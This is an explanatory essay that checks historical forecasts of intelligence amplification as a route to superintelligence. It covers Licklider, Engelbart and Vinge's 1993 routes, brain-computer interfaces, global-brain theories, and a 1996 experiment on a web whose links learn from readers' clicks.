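# Brain-computer interfaces and networked people as routes to superintelligence

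## What intelligence amplification means and how the forecasts can be checked

Superintelligence is an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Most people who expect it think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), in which a machine thinks on its own. Some forecasters took other routes, meaning kinds of technology by which superintelligence might first arise, just as seriously. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes, two of which combine people with computers. In one, a person and a computer become so closely connected that together they amount to a superhuman mind. In the other, a large computer network and its users become intelligent together. Vinge called both of these intelligence amplification (IA) and thought it very likely that IA would prove easier than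 AI.

As of December 2026, we can check Vinge's forecast for those two routes against more than thirty years of events, and earlier versions of the idea against about seventy.

### One task done two ways

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart imagined an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, with a computer as his "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation into a steep hillside, then types in a six-inch floor slab and twelve-inch concrete walls, and the computer redraws the scene. He looks at it from the road above, moves the structure about five feet, and looks again. He wants to know whether the windows will dazzle drivers. The computer calculates that one window will reflect strong light onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

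An AI system could also design the building without an architect. A client would describe the site, the budget and the future occupants, and the system would generate layouts, check each one for glare and congestion, discard the failures and return a finished set of drawings. The building and most of the arithmetic might be the same as when an architect works with Engelbart's clerk, but the AI system would have the ideas and judge them. The clerk can draw quickly but needs an architect to decide what to draw.

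Intelligence amplification raises what people can achieve mentally by joining them to tools or to each other, rather than by building a separate mind. It need not change the brain, and Engelbart said he was not trying to increase "native human intelligence". In his account, the whole system of a trained person, a language, a set of methods and some equipment becomes more intelligent.

A person's presence in a system doesn't show whether the system amplifies human intelligence or replaces it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described large control installations that were meant to be fully automatic, where the operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He did not count this as partnership. A person who approves a machine's work may likewise be directing it, or may only be needed until the next version.

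### What Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart predicted

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on the theory of control and wrote about "amplifying intelligence" in 1956. Ashby argued that solving a problem means picking the right item from a set of possibilities. A child naming an object picks one word out of all words, and a chess player picks one move. If intelligence is largely the power to select well, anything that increases that power increases intelligence.

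Ashby thought a machine could select better than the person who made it, and he illustrated this with a small calculation. Suppose a water bath needs a nudge up or down 100 times a day to stay at a steady temperature. Over a year that makes 36,500 choices between two options, or 36,500 bits. If designing a thermostat takes 1,000 bits' worth of choices, the owner gets 36,500 bits of correct choices in return, an amplification of about 36. The thermostat gets the extra information from the bath, much as a crane gets its power from coal rather than from its driver.

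The same reasoning was supposed to scale up to problems beyond any human. A report in TIME's *Science* section, which compared Ashby's machine to a bulldozer, quoted his starting point: "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". The difficulty is finding them, and Ashby pointed out that search can be far quicker than it looks. To find one particular atom among 10⁷³ by inspecting them singly is hopeless. If one can instead ask which half of the remaining atoms contains it, and get an answer every second, the job takes about 243 questions, or just over four minutes. (That "if" carries a lot of weight. Few hard problems come with a way of ruling out half the wrong answers at a stroke.)

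Ashby held that people could now amplify intellectual power deliberately, as they had long amplified muscle, and he raised the possibility of a regulator with much more than human capacity that would deal with the ills of society. He gave no date. It is less clear that he belongs in the history of *human* amplification. *Participatory AI* (2025), a paper on democratic control of AI, credits him with the view that intelligence emerges from the interaction of human and machine. The thermostat doesn't fit that view well, because it keeps working when its owner is away. Krippendorff's dictionary entry in *Intelligence Amplification* is closer to Ashby's text. It describes one system that generates possible courses of action and another that selects among them, in a loop that stops when a candidate meets a criterion set from outside. Humans contribute by building the machine and choosing the criterion.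 Krippendorff's example, which most people would now call AI, is a chess program that searches more moves than its programmer could and remembers its successes and failures better.

Licklider made the person a full part of the system. He hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly". People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer did the searching, calculating and plotting between decisions. His evidence for the size of the gain came from tracking what he did in the hours he counted as work in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For instance, to compare six experiments on the intelligibility of speech, he spent several hours converting their figures to a common measure, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds.

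Licklider admitted that the figure came from observing only himself. If it is right, and a computer did all the preparatory work instantly, the same thinking would take 15 per cent of the time, so he would get through it between six and seven times as fast. That would be an enormous gain for a scientist, but still a long way from superintelligence. This calculation leaves out Licklider's second argument, that clerical effort had also determined, to an embarrassing degree, which problems he attempted. A computer that removed that effort might change what people thought about as well as how quickly.

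His forecast is unusual because it grants that machines alone would eventually dominate thinking. Before that, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He based its length on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He was firmer about the equipment. He thought it reasonable to envision, in ten or fifteen years, a "thinking center" that combined a library with a shared computer, and from there a network of such centres. He thought practically useful speech recognition might take five years.

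Engelbart did not concede that machines would surpass people, and he thought work on amplifying human intelligence could start before anyone understood the brain or built cleverer computers. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving a person minute-by-minute use of a computer with a screen, together with new ways of working that exploited it. He argued that even a machine that only let writers copy and rearrange text would do far more than speed up typing. If redrafting were easy, a writer could put down thoughts in any order, work with more of them at once, and take on more complicated arguments.

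He wanted to begin with computer programmers, partly because a program either works or doesn't, which makes improvement easy to see, and partly because the researchers were programmers too, so each tool they built would help them build the next. He proposed to have a group of four to six people work on this, and to bring in more formal science only if no gains were obvious after a year or so. He saw no reason not to expect gains in personal intellectual effectiveness comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships. He gave no number or date, but in speed, an airliner is roughly fifty times as fast as a horse.

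*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, contrasts Licklider's "philosophical and organismic" vision with Engelbart's engineering programme, and describes Engelbart as having developed his independently. The contrast is overdrawn. Half of Licklider's paper is about memory, programming languages and displays, and Engelbart's report lists that paper among its references. The review is right that Engelbart's programme produced working tools. In 1968 he publicly demonstrated hypertext, live text editing and the computer mouse. It is much harder to establish whether those tools gave their users anything like the intellectual equivalent of air travel.

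### Brain-computer interfaces and language models

Licklider envisioned people and computers tightly coupled through pencils, screens and speech. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a more literal form of that coupling. Nerve cells signal to one another with small electrical pulses, and electrodes can pick up that activity from outside the head or from inside the skull, on or in the brain. A device with electrodes inside the skull is called an implant. A program called a decoder then turns the recorded signals into cursor movements, letters or words. It typically learns to do this from recordings made while the user attempts known movements or sentences.

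All of that is reading from the brain. Writing to the brain means stimulating its tissue, usually with small currents, so that the user perceives something, such as a spot of light or a touch on the hand. Success at one doesn't bring success at the other. A person who controls a computer through a reading implant still gets the computer's answers through the eyes and ears. The usual measure of a link in either direction is its bit rate, the amount of useful information it carries per second.

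A language model is an AI system trained to predict what comes next in a text. It learns from an enormous quantity of writing, most of it by people. Further training, some of it on human judgments of its answers, makes it useful for answering questions, writing, programming and operating other software. Such a model can assist the architect as a clerk or do the architect's job itself, so whether a given case is amplification depends on how people use the model.

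### Four questions for a forecast

A forecast about any of these technologies can be partly right, so it helps to check separately whether the predicted development happened, whether it happened by the predicted date and through the predicted mechanism, and whether it came before or after AI as predicted.

Licklider's remark about speech recognition shows that a forecast can be right in some respects and wrong in others. He had in mind a machine that would recognise about 2,000 words of clear dictation, and he thought several organisations would happily undertake to build one within five years, by 1965. Such speech recognition did arrive, but decades late. He did rather well on the mechanism. He reported a feeling among some researchers that programs could learn to recognise speech without much knowledge of how speech works, and the systems that eventually succeeded relied heavily on statistics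 drawn from recordings. The ranking hardly applies, since he wanted speech recognition as part of the partnership, not as a competitor to it.

Dates are often the weakest part of these forecasts. A prediction that a period of use may last 10 years or 500 can hardly turn out wrong, and Ashby and Engelbart gave no date for their largest claims. Vinge did better by writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates expressly to avoid the kind of prediction that always stays thirty years away. His window is still open in December 2026, so his forecast has not yet failed.

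The question about mechanism helps avoid crediting a forecast for a coincidence. Suppose a company trains a superintelligent AI in a data centre and millions of people use it over the internet. Someone who had predicted a superintelligent network could claim success. But if the AI would still be superintelligent with every user disconnected, the users were not part of the mind, and the forecast was wrong about the cause. Ranking matters because the forecasts were about what would come *first*. If an implant made its owner superintelligent in 2060, a generation after AI had reached that level, it would show that amplification can work but would not support the claim that it was the easier route.

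These questions can't be answered while the prediction stays vague, and "the network wakes up" is very vague. Vinge's essay supports two readings of it. The loose reading comes from his remark that every improvement in people's ability to find information and pass it on is, in some sense, an increase over natural intelligence. The forecast cannot fail on this reading, because the telephone and the public library had already fulfilled it before he wrote. The strict reading is that a network and its users might become a single "superhumanly intelligent entity". The combination would have to outperform the best human minds in nearly every field, and the ability would have to belong to the whole rather than to one brilliant member or one program running on the network.

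Even the strict reading of a network "waking up" has to be limited to performance, because there is no agreed test for awareness in a network. Performance can be tested by giving a connected group a set of problems and comparing its results with those of its best member working alone, or with those of the software by itself. Claims about interfaces also have a strict and a loose reading. On the strict reading, a person with the device must outperform the best unaided minds at almost everything. On the loose reading, any link closer than a keyboard counts. Evidence for the loose reading is plentiful, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the strict one. Vinge's claim was about superhumanity and should be tested against the strict reading, while Engelbart should be judged by the looser standard he set himself, since he promised better problem-solving and never a superhuman mind.

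## Vernor Vinge's 1993 case for interfaces and networks

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than ours, and that the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He called this event the Singularity, meaning a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working. He saw four ways to reach it, and listed them in this order:

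1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network and its users "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that it is reasonable to call the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge argued that the second and third routes were probably easier than the first, so the order is not a ranking. He expected one of the four to succeed between 2005 and 2030. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

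Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is a better guide to AI than to intelligence amplification (IA). He thought self-aware machines would need hardware substantially more powerful than the brain, because their programmers would make many false starts. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power.

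A person using a computer doesn't have to wait for hardware that matches the brain, because they already have a brain. So if the minority were right, IA should have become the more promising route. Vinge concluded instead that there might then be no Singularity, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and progress would level off. That conclusion is strange if IA is the easier route, and it suggests that he still thought of AI as the main one.

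### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge's central argument was that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Someone building an AI must first find out what a mind is and then construct one, while someone amplifying a person only has to add to a mind that already sees, talks, plans and learns.

He also thought IA was already well under way, mostly through the work of engineers who didn't recognise it as such. If every improvement in finding and sharing information is already a gain over natural intelligence, IA needs no single breakthrough and can arrive through ordinary work on screens, databases and networks. As evidence, he claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation, even without a network connection, could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence".

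Vinge reported no trial of this. Psychologists design intelligence tests to rank unaided people, so some unaided people can answer even the hardest questions. Even a perfect score would therefore put the pair only at the top of the human range on such questions, without showing that the pair had exceeded that range. The computer would also make some questions trivial. Looking up the meaning of a rare word is useful, but it doesn't demonstrate the ability that the examiner wanted to measure.

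Vinge offered two precedents from biology, which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life as we know it began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. The biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution. The first is an odd choice, since humans correspond to the crystals in the analogy, and if Cairns-Smith was right, the crystal life disappeared while its adjunct flourished. Margulis's partnerships are a more encouraging model, since both partners survive in many of them.

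### The project list

Vinge wanted researchers to see network and interface work as equal in profundity to AI research. He did not want AI research ignored or cut, and he expected AI and IA research to benefit each other. He listed projects that would matter more if researchers took this view. Although he didn't present them as predictions, several are specific enough to serve as predictions, because they imply that a particular combination of people and machines will do better than either does separately.

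Vinge's clearest example is chess. Programs in 1993 could already beat almost all human players, and he asked how much work had gone into letting a person use that power "to get something even better". He proposed that at least some tournaments admit human-computer teams, hoping that competition would spur IA research as it had spurred work on chess programs. His proposal implies that a team will beat the best program playing alone, which anyone can test by counting wins. That forecast could hold for a while and then fail if programs improve until the person has nothing to add.

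The idea was older than Vinge had realised. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (2013) reprints the essay with notes he added in 2003, after rereading a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Good is best known for predicting an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs still cleverer ones. Vinge found that Good had also proposed human-computer chess teams and speculated that a symbiosis of people and machines might be an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge also noted that the former world champion Garry Kasparov had by then developed matches between computer-assisted players, though as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still didn't admit such teams.

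Another project concerned hill climbing, in which a program treats every possible solution as a point on a landscape, with better solutions higher up, and keeps stepping uphill. The program can easily get stuck on a minor peak. Vinge suggested displays and controls that would let a person steer the search by intuition, even on landscapes with far more than three dimensions. He wanted something similar in art, and praised Karl Sims, whose programs bred images by generating variations from which a person picked the most appealing.

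Vinge complained that decision support systems, which help people choose between courses of action, worked too much like oracles, with the program giving information and the user receiving it. He wanted the user to guide the program as well. People now do roughly this when they correct a language model's draft and send it back for another attempt. This would confirm his forecast only if the guidance made the result better than the program's unguided work.

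Vinge also asked for mobile access to computers and networks. He noted that companies already had commercial reasons to develop it, and smartphones have since brought it to billions of people. This item is the easiest to mark as correct but perhaps the least informative, because it predicts a device and not what the device will do for its owner's mind.

Vinge set a more demanding standard for local networks. He wanted groupware, the already popular software for working together, to produce teams "more effective than their component members", and suggested treating the group as a "combination organism" that needed its own rules of order. The software might keep a discussion on topic better than a chairman could, and might separate what each member knew from that member's ego. He limited the proposal to teams with a shared task, and warned that in a political meeting the same automation would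 enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. He didn't specify whether a team had to outperform its average member or its best one; the latter would be a much bolder forecast.

The largest project was the internet as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge thought it was progressing fastest of all, and that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". His evidence came from Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups that was popular before the web. He believed that the computer systems of the time would have broken down under their own complexity if their maintainers could not have drawn on the Usenet "group mind". He also saw the network's anarchic growth as a sign of its potential.

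Vinge's argument requires networked people to have thoughts that no individual could have, but his Usenet example only shows a network distributing what individuals already know. When an administrator posts a question about a broken mail server and a stranger answers it overnight, the network has found one person who knew the answer and carried the message. That is a large practical benefit, but it falls well short of a mind made of millions of people. The 2013 reprint keeps the sentence about the internet's speed of progress but omits the prediction that the internet might come first, possibly just to save space.

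### Links into the brain

Vinge distinguished these everyday projects from direct connections between brains and computers, which he described as a long-time dream of science fiction on which some concrete work had begun. He started with artificial limbs, since engineers could already make devices that passed signals between nerves and silicon. He then gave two figures that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

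Vinge thought direct links into the brain might be feasible at low data rates because people are good at learning. If the user can adapt to the device, the surgeon doesn't have to choose exactly the right neurons. Even 100 bits per second, he wrote, would be of great use to stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. That rate would be enough to spell out words faster than most people talk. Picking one symbol from a set of 32 takes five bits, so 100 bits per second would allow 20 symbols a second, or around 200 words a minute.

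At the high end, Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about 1 million bits per second. Learning would not be enough for this, because engineers would also have to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision". Even then, the connection would use the same path as the eyes, which a sighted person can already fill by looking at a screen.

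Vinge most wanted to amplify intelligence through a fast connection added to the existing senses, but he warned that this made the problem "vastly more intractable". Putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it". The optic nerve leads to tissue that developed along with it and can interpret its signals, but a new channel would have no such tissue. Vinge suggested having the grid in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. He expected no amplification in the first years, but hoped that the experiments might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

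Implanting the grid before birth fits badly with Vinge's dates. Even if the animal work had gone well and doctors had been willing to try the method on people, a child would have had to receive the grid by about 2010 to be twenty when his window closes in 2030. The version of the interface route with the strongest case for producing a superhuman mind was therefore also the slowest of his proposals, because each trial would last until the child grew up.

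Vinge cared about bandwidth because he thought fast links between minds would be part of what made them superhuman. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a humanlike mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech or writing allows, until it became possible to copy and merge parts of a self.

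### Does it help to start from a working brain?

Vinge's argument is most convincing when the plan is to leave the brain alone. A person at a workstation brings judgment, language and common sense that no programmer in 1993 knew how to write, and benefits from the machine at once. But an unmodified brain still reads at the same speed and holds the same few things in mind, so whatever the person must do personally limits the whole system, as in Licklider's estimate of his own working time. To get past that limit, either the computer must take over some of the thinking, which moves the system towards AI, or someone must improve the brain.

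Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to avoid a difficulty facing AI researchers, who would first have to find out "what we really are". Improving the brain brings that difficulty back. Evolution solved the hard development problems but left no documentation, and Vinge's proposed fast channel to the brain required detailed knowledge of how the brain handles vision.

Fifteen years later, neuroscientists still saw that knowledge as distant. The science writer John Horgan collected their objections in *The Singularity* (2008), a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum by Zorpette, Horgan and others. Andrew Schwartz of the University of Pittsburgh had shown that monkeys could learn to control robotic arms through chips in the part of the brain that directs movement, but he said that nobody knew how the brain encodes memories. Wolf Singer, of the Max Planck Institute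 for Brain Research, thought the brain probably used many different codes. Horgan added that surgeons have to insert electrodes through holes drilled in the skull, which risks infection and brain damage.

Schwartz's monkeys learned to use the device although nobody had deciphered the brain as a whole. Vinge was counting on this flexibility for slow links, so the result supports him on that point. Whether it would also work for sending knowledge into the brain is much less clear. A monkey learning to move an arm can watch the arm and correct its mistakes, but someone receiving an encoded memory of organic chemistry would have nothing comparable to watch.

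The other half of the comparison has also aged badly. Vinge assumed that AI would require people to understand the mind and then build machines that are "all of that". Developers built language models without a theory of the brain and without reproducing everything a person is. Vinge came close to seeing this possibility in his 2003 notes. He wrote that the strongest argument against a Singularity was that engineers might never organise powerful hardware into something superhuman, and he named the "teaching" of machines, on biological models, as a possible solution. If a machine can be taught, its makers don't need to know what we really are, and most of IA's advantage disappears.

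Vinge was right that starting from a working brain gives IA a head start. He also needed to show that IA would reach superintelligence first, which depends as much on the rate of improvement as on the starting point. Programmers can copy an AI system, change it, test it and discard the failures within weeks, and nobody can do that with a person's brain.

### Doubts about safety

Vinge had hoped that IA would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it happen. By the end of his list he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and that a creature designed from scratch might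 be much more benign than one built on "fang and talon". He did not find the network route clearly safer either, since some people would regard an internet that woke up along with all mankind as a nightmare.

The comparison with a creature designed from scratch depends heavily on the designers. Earlier in the same essay, Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. If that is right, human baggage would still influence the machine through the people who choose which one to build.

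Vinge (2005) returned to the problem in notes for a talk at a conference on accelerating change. He credited the fear of evolutionary baggage to his friend Mike Gannis, who said there was only one person he would trust to become a god first, and patted himself on the chest. Vinge accepted the objection, though not Gannis's exception for himself, and offered two remedies. First, since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, governments and others should encourage public research. Second, as many people as possible should benefit from it, because humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". Both remedies address the sinister elite, but they do little about the baggage, which would spread along with amplified intelligence.

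### How Vinge revised the routes

In his 2005 notes, Vinge also recommended IA for a different reason, as a way of trying for a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, rather than a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and which he found it very difficult to be optimistic about. IA might not slow the transition, but it could let researchers keep up with events and exert some control, and together with the internet it could get very large numbers of thoughtful people working on the problem. He didn't repeat the claim that IA was the easier route. His list of routes still included AI, the internet and IA, but it now treated biological enhancement as a branch of IA and added "fine-grained distributed systems", meaning enormous numbers of small networked processors.

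Vinge remained most optimistic about the network. In *2020 Computing*, Vinge (2006) described the internet as a "creativity machine" made of a few hundred million computers, the links between them and some millions of people, and said it had already changed science by helping researchers collaborate. He was describing what people do with a network and did not suggest that anything had woken up. In his 2003 notes, he had wondered whether a combination of humanity and technology would be self-aware, and whether intelligence needs self-awareness only within a certain range of sizes.

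By 2008 Vinge had five scenarios and expected the Singularity to come from some combination of them. "Signs of the Singularity", his essay for the IEEE Spectrum issue, treated biological enhancement as a separate scenario again and recast the small processors as "Digital Gaia", a network embedded in the everyday world. He still expected the Singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe. He thought the goal of the IA scenario was near, and imagined a display in the user's field of view that combined internet search with mathematical modelling to give a kind of synthetic intuition. He admitted that the internet scenario was the one most likely to leave people arguing over whether the Singularity had happened, which makes that forecast very hard to prove wrong.

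The same essay describes a hard takeoff that leaves little room for amplified people. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, a research group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge based this partly on how fast malicious software can spread. A person can't learn to use a new sense in a few hours. Vinge told Orban in a 2008 interview (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*) that people would probably have their intelligence enhanced if the transition took a long time. In a talk that Brand summarised in *Vernor Vinge*, he expected AIs to drive the transformation once they could educate and empower themselves.

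Vinge was most direct about the limits of the human part in his notes for a 2010 talk to AI researchers (Vinge, 2010). He kept his earlier dates and still listed IA and "computer networks plus humanity" among the paths. He liked the writer David Brin's idea that computers might act as an extra layer of the brain, supplying processing power while the organic part supplied desires and goals. But he remarked that biological life "doesn't have legs" here, apparently meaning that it couldn't keep improving as machines would. He likewise noted that however good the connections in a network become, the human side stops at a few billion people, while the machine side has far more room to grow. As the machine side grows, the network depends less on its users.

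## Forecasts that the internet would become a mind

Vinge wrote only a few paragraphs about a network and its users waking up, but other writers built whole theories around the idea, usually under the name "global brain". In these theories, people and computers joined by the internet form, or will form, one thinking system. The idea is older than the internet. H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain" that would make all knowledge available to everyone, and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a "noosphere", a layer of thought surrounding the planet. From the 1980s onwards, forecasters tried to explain how a global brain might physically come about, and a few gave dates.

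"Waking up" can mean at least three things here: that the network becomes conscious, that it acts as a single agent with its own goals, or that people using the network solve problems no person could solve alone. Writers on the global brain often shift between these claims, but none of them guarantees the others. A company acts as an agent when it sues a competitor, yet hardly anyone thinks the company is conscious. Volunteers can work together to map every street in a country, which none of them could do alone, without creating an additional mind.

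### Counting the cells of a global brain

The physicist and philosopher Peter Russell first published *The Global Brain* in the early 1980s. He announced a "critical shift from personal to global consciousness" when he presented a later edition. In an online discussion with other theorists, he said that "consciousness" was the wrong word, because the new state would be as far beyond it as our consciousness is beyond the life of a simple organism.

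*The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (Mayer-Kress and Barczys, 1995) explains Russell's argument that evolution has several times reached a new level of organisation when a system had about 10 billion units, coupled tightly but flexibly. A simple cell has roughly that many atoms, and the human cortex, which handles perception and thinking, has roughly that many nerve cells. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, so the next transition seemed close. In *Towards a Global Brain*, a chapter from a later edition, Russell added a comparison with the embryo. The fetal brain first produces nerve cells very quickly, and once that slows down, the cells start making connections. Human population growth is likewise slowing while telecommunications connect people already alive.

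Russell set no year, and his threshold is too loose to imply one. If 5.7 billion counts as near 10 billion, nobody can say when humanity crosses the line. The number is also weak evidence by itself, since a human liver has far more than 10 billion cells in close chemical contact and doesn't think. Mayer-Kress and Barczys partly conceded this by requiring connections of "the right kind" and by stressing how much the brain's regions and cell types differ. They also counted computers as active parts of the system, with each user at a workstation corresponding to a nerve cell and each packet of data to a signal between cells. They expected this system to solve problems by processing information at a higher level than individuals can.

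*We Are the Web* (Kelly, 2005) treated the internet, its devices and the people using them as one "Machine". Kelly, the founding editor of the technology magazine Wired, put the number of links between its static pages at a trillion and the number of synapses in the brain, the junctions between nerve cells, at about 100 times that. He pointed out that the Machine, unlike the brain, was doubling in size every few years. Seven doublings would more than close the gap, by 2019 if each took two years or by 2026 if each took three.

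High Scalability's *Scalability Perspectives 4* reproduces a later estimate by Kelly that included pages websites generate on request. Kelly compared the resulting 55 trillion links with the brain's 100 billion to 100 trillion synapses and concluded that the Machine was worth about "1 HB", or one human brain. His range for synapses implies anything from half a brain to 550 brains. Long Now (2014) reported his current tallies as 55 trillion links, one quintillion transistors and 100 billion clicks a day. The transistor and click figures are the same as those he gave in 2005, although the Machine should have doubled several times in between, so they are better understood as round numbers for "an enormous amount" than as measurements.

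Kelly (2008), in *Infoporn*, forecast that by 2040 the internet, as a planetary computer, will have as much processing power as all 7 billion human brains. The forecast is still open and may well come true, but processing power isn't intelligence. The AI researcher Mark Humphrys, quoted in Explain that Stuff's *The Internet and the brain*, dismissed simple comparisons between the net and the brain as "vague and unconvincing analogies". Mayer-Kress and Barczys had admitted that their analogy was imperfect but said that nothing better was available.

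The problem is worse for consciousness, because counting parts can't show whether a system is conscious without a theory of which arrangements are conscious. The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable* (2012) presents a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who looks for such a theory in the activity of billions of nerve cells. If he finds one, somebody could apply it to the internet.

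### A web that learns from its readers

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, wanted a mechanism that would explain how the network could think. In *The Global Superorganism*, he complained that earlier accounts mostly stayed at the level of metaphor, and in *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* he wrote that no proposal he had read explained clearly how the network would learn, think or solve problems. The mechanism he developed with his colleague Johan Bollen is the most precise in these forecasts.

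Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, began by listing what the web lacked. It stored information but pursued no goals with it, and it had no means of correcting its own mistakes. Web designers added links by hand, often badly. Bollen and Heylighen proposed to let readers' movements determine the links. The system would keep a strength for every possible link from one page to another, display only the strongest on each page, and adjust the strengths by three rules:

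- **Frequency.** When a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity.** When a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- **Symmetry.** When a reader goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

The frequency, transitivity and symmetry rules all adapt an idea from brain science, that a connection grows stronger when the cells at both ends are active at about the same time. The frequency rule strengthens links that readers already use, while the other two add candidate links that no reader has chosen yet. Bollen and Heylighen picked 0.5 and 0.3 more or less arbitrarily and didn't think the exact values mattered.

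Suppose there are pages about dogs, cats and mice. The dog page displays a link to cats but none to mice, because the link from dogs to mice is 2.2 points weaker than the weakest displayed link. Five readers in turn go from dogs to cats to mice, and nobody uses the weakest displayed link in the meantime. The table gives the strength each link has gained.

| Link | After one reader | After five readers | After a sixth goes straight from dogs to mice |
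|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs to cats | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cats to mice | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Dogs to mice | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cats to dogs | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mice to cats | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mice to dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The fifth reader raises the link from dogs to mice to 2.5 points, enough for it to appear. The sixth reader can therefore go directly from dogs to mice, skipping cats, which gives the reverse link, from mice to dogs, its first points. If later readers go on from mice to cheese, a link from dogs to cheese also starts to gain points, so a long path can shrink to a single click.

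Some of these shortcuts are silly. Bollen and Heylighen expected frequency to correct them, since readers would ignore a bad link while better ones overtook it. This correction is limited because none of the rules lowers a link's score. A bad link falls in the ranking only when other links gain more points, and everyone who passes through mice on the way to cheese gives the bad link another half point.

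To test the rules, Bollen and Heylighen built a web of 150 pages, one for each of the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts. The links started at small random strengths. A visitor saw a word and the ten words most strongly linked to it, clicked the one they thought was most closely associated with it, and arrived at that word's page to choose again. Visitors could ask for ten more words, though most didn't. Bollen and Heylighen recruited visitors through newsgroups and mailing lists and ran the experiment twice, with more than 600 people each time, adding the symmetry rule only in the second run. The average visitor left after about ten clicks.

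The web organised itself quickly. About 2,500 clicks were enough to give most words sensible links, although some 22,500 links were possible. The page for "mind" at first linked to "table", "order", "figure" and "party", but after 4,200 clicks across the whole web, its list began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". The words also formed groups with related meanings, such as time and control. The two runs began with different random links and had different visitors, and their groups overlapped by 76 per cent. Bollen and Heylighen found this encouraging but not conclusive. In the second run, at least 6 of the 20 strongest links had gained points from transitivity or symmetry before visitors began clicking them, so these two rules had produced links that people then found useful.

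The method also favoured popular words. They attracted visitors, whose clicks strengthened the links leading to those words, while less visited words had little chance to develop links and stayed poorly connected. Symmetry reduced the problem in the second run by creating paths out of the popular group.

This result is good evidence that a web can pick up knowledge its readers share without anyone organising it. It is much weaker evidence that a web could become a mind beyond any person's, because every visitor already knew that "mind" goes with "thought". One patient person could probably have written equally good lists for all 150 words, but Bollen and Heylighen did not make that comparison.

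They did answer the criticism that learning from clicks would reinforce conventional wisdom. They argued that links compete only with others on the same page, and that a specialised page attracts specialists, who as a group know more about the subject than the page's author. This is the better argument that a network could surpass individuals, but the experiment used common nouns, on which nobody is a specialist, so it did not test this argument.

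### From remembering to thinking

*The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) describes learning as the first stage, followed by a web that thinks using a method called spreading activation. A question activates the pages that match it, and the activation passes along their links in proportion to each link's strength, adding up where several paths meet. The paper's example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. An ordinary search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" fails if nobody has written about that habit. But activation can spread from "dog" to "animal", from "licking" to "touching" and from "mirror" to "glass", and so reach a document about animals that like to touch glass.

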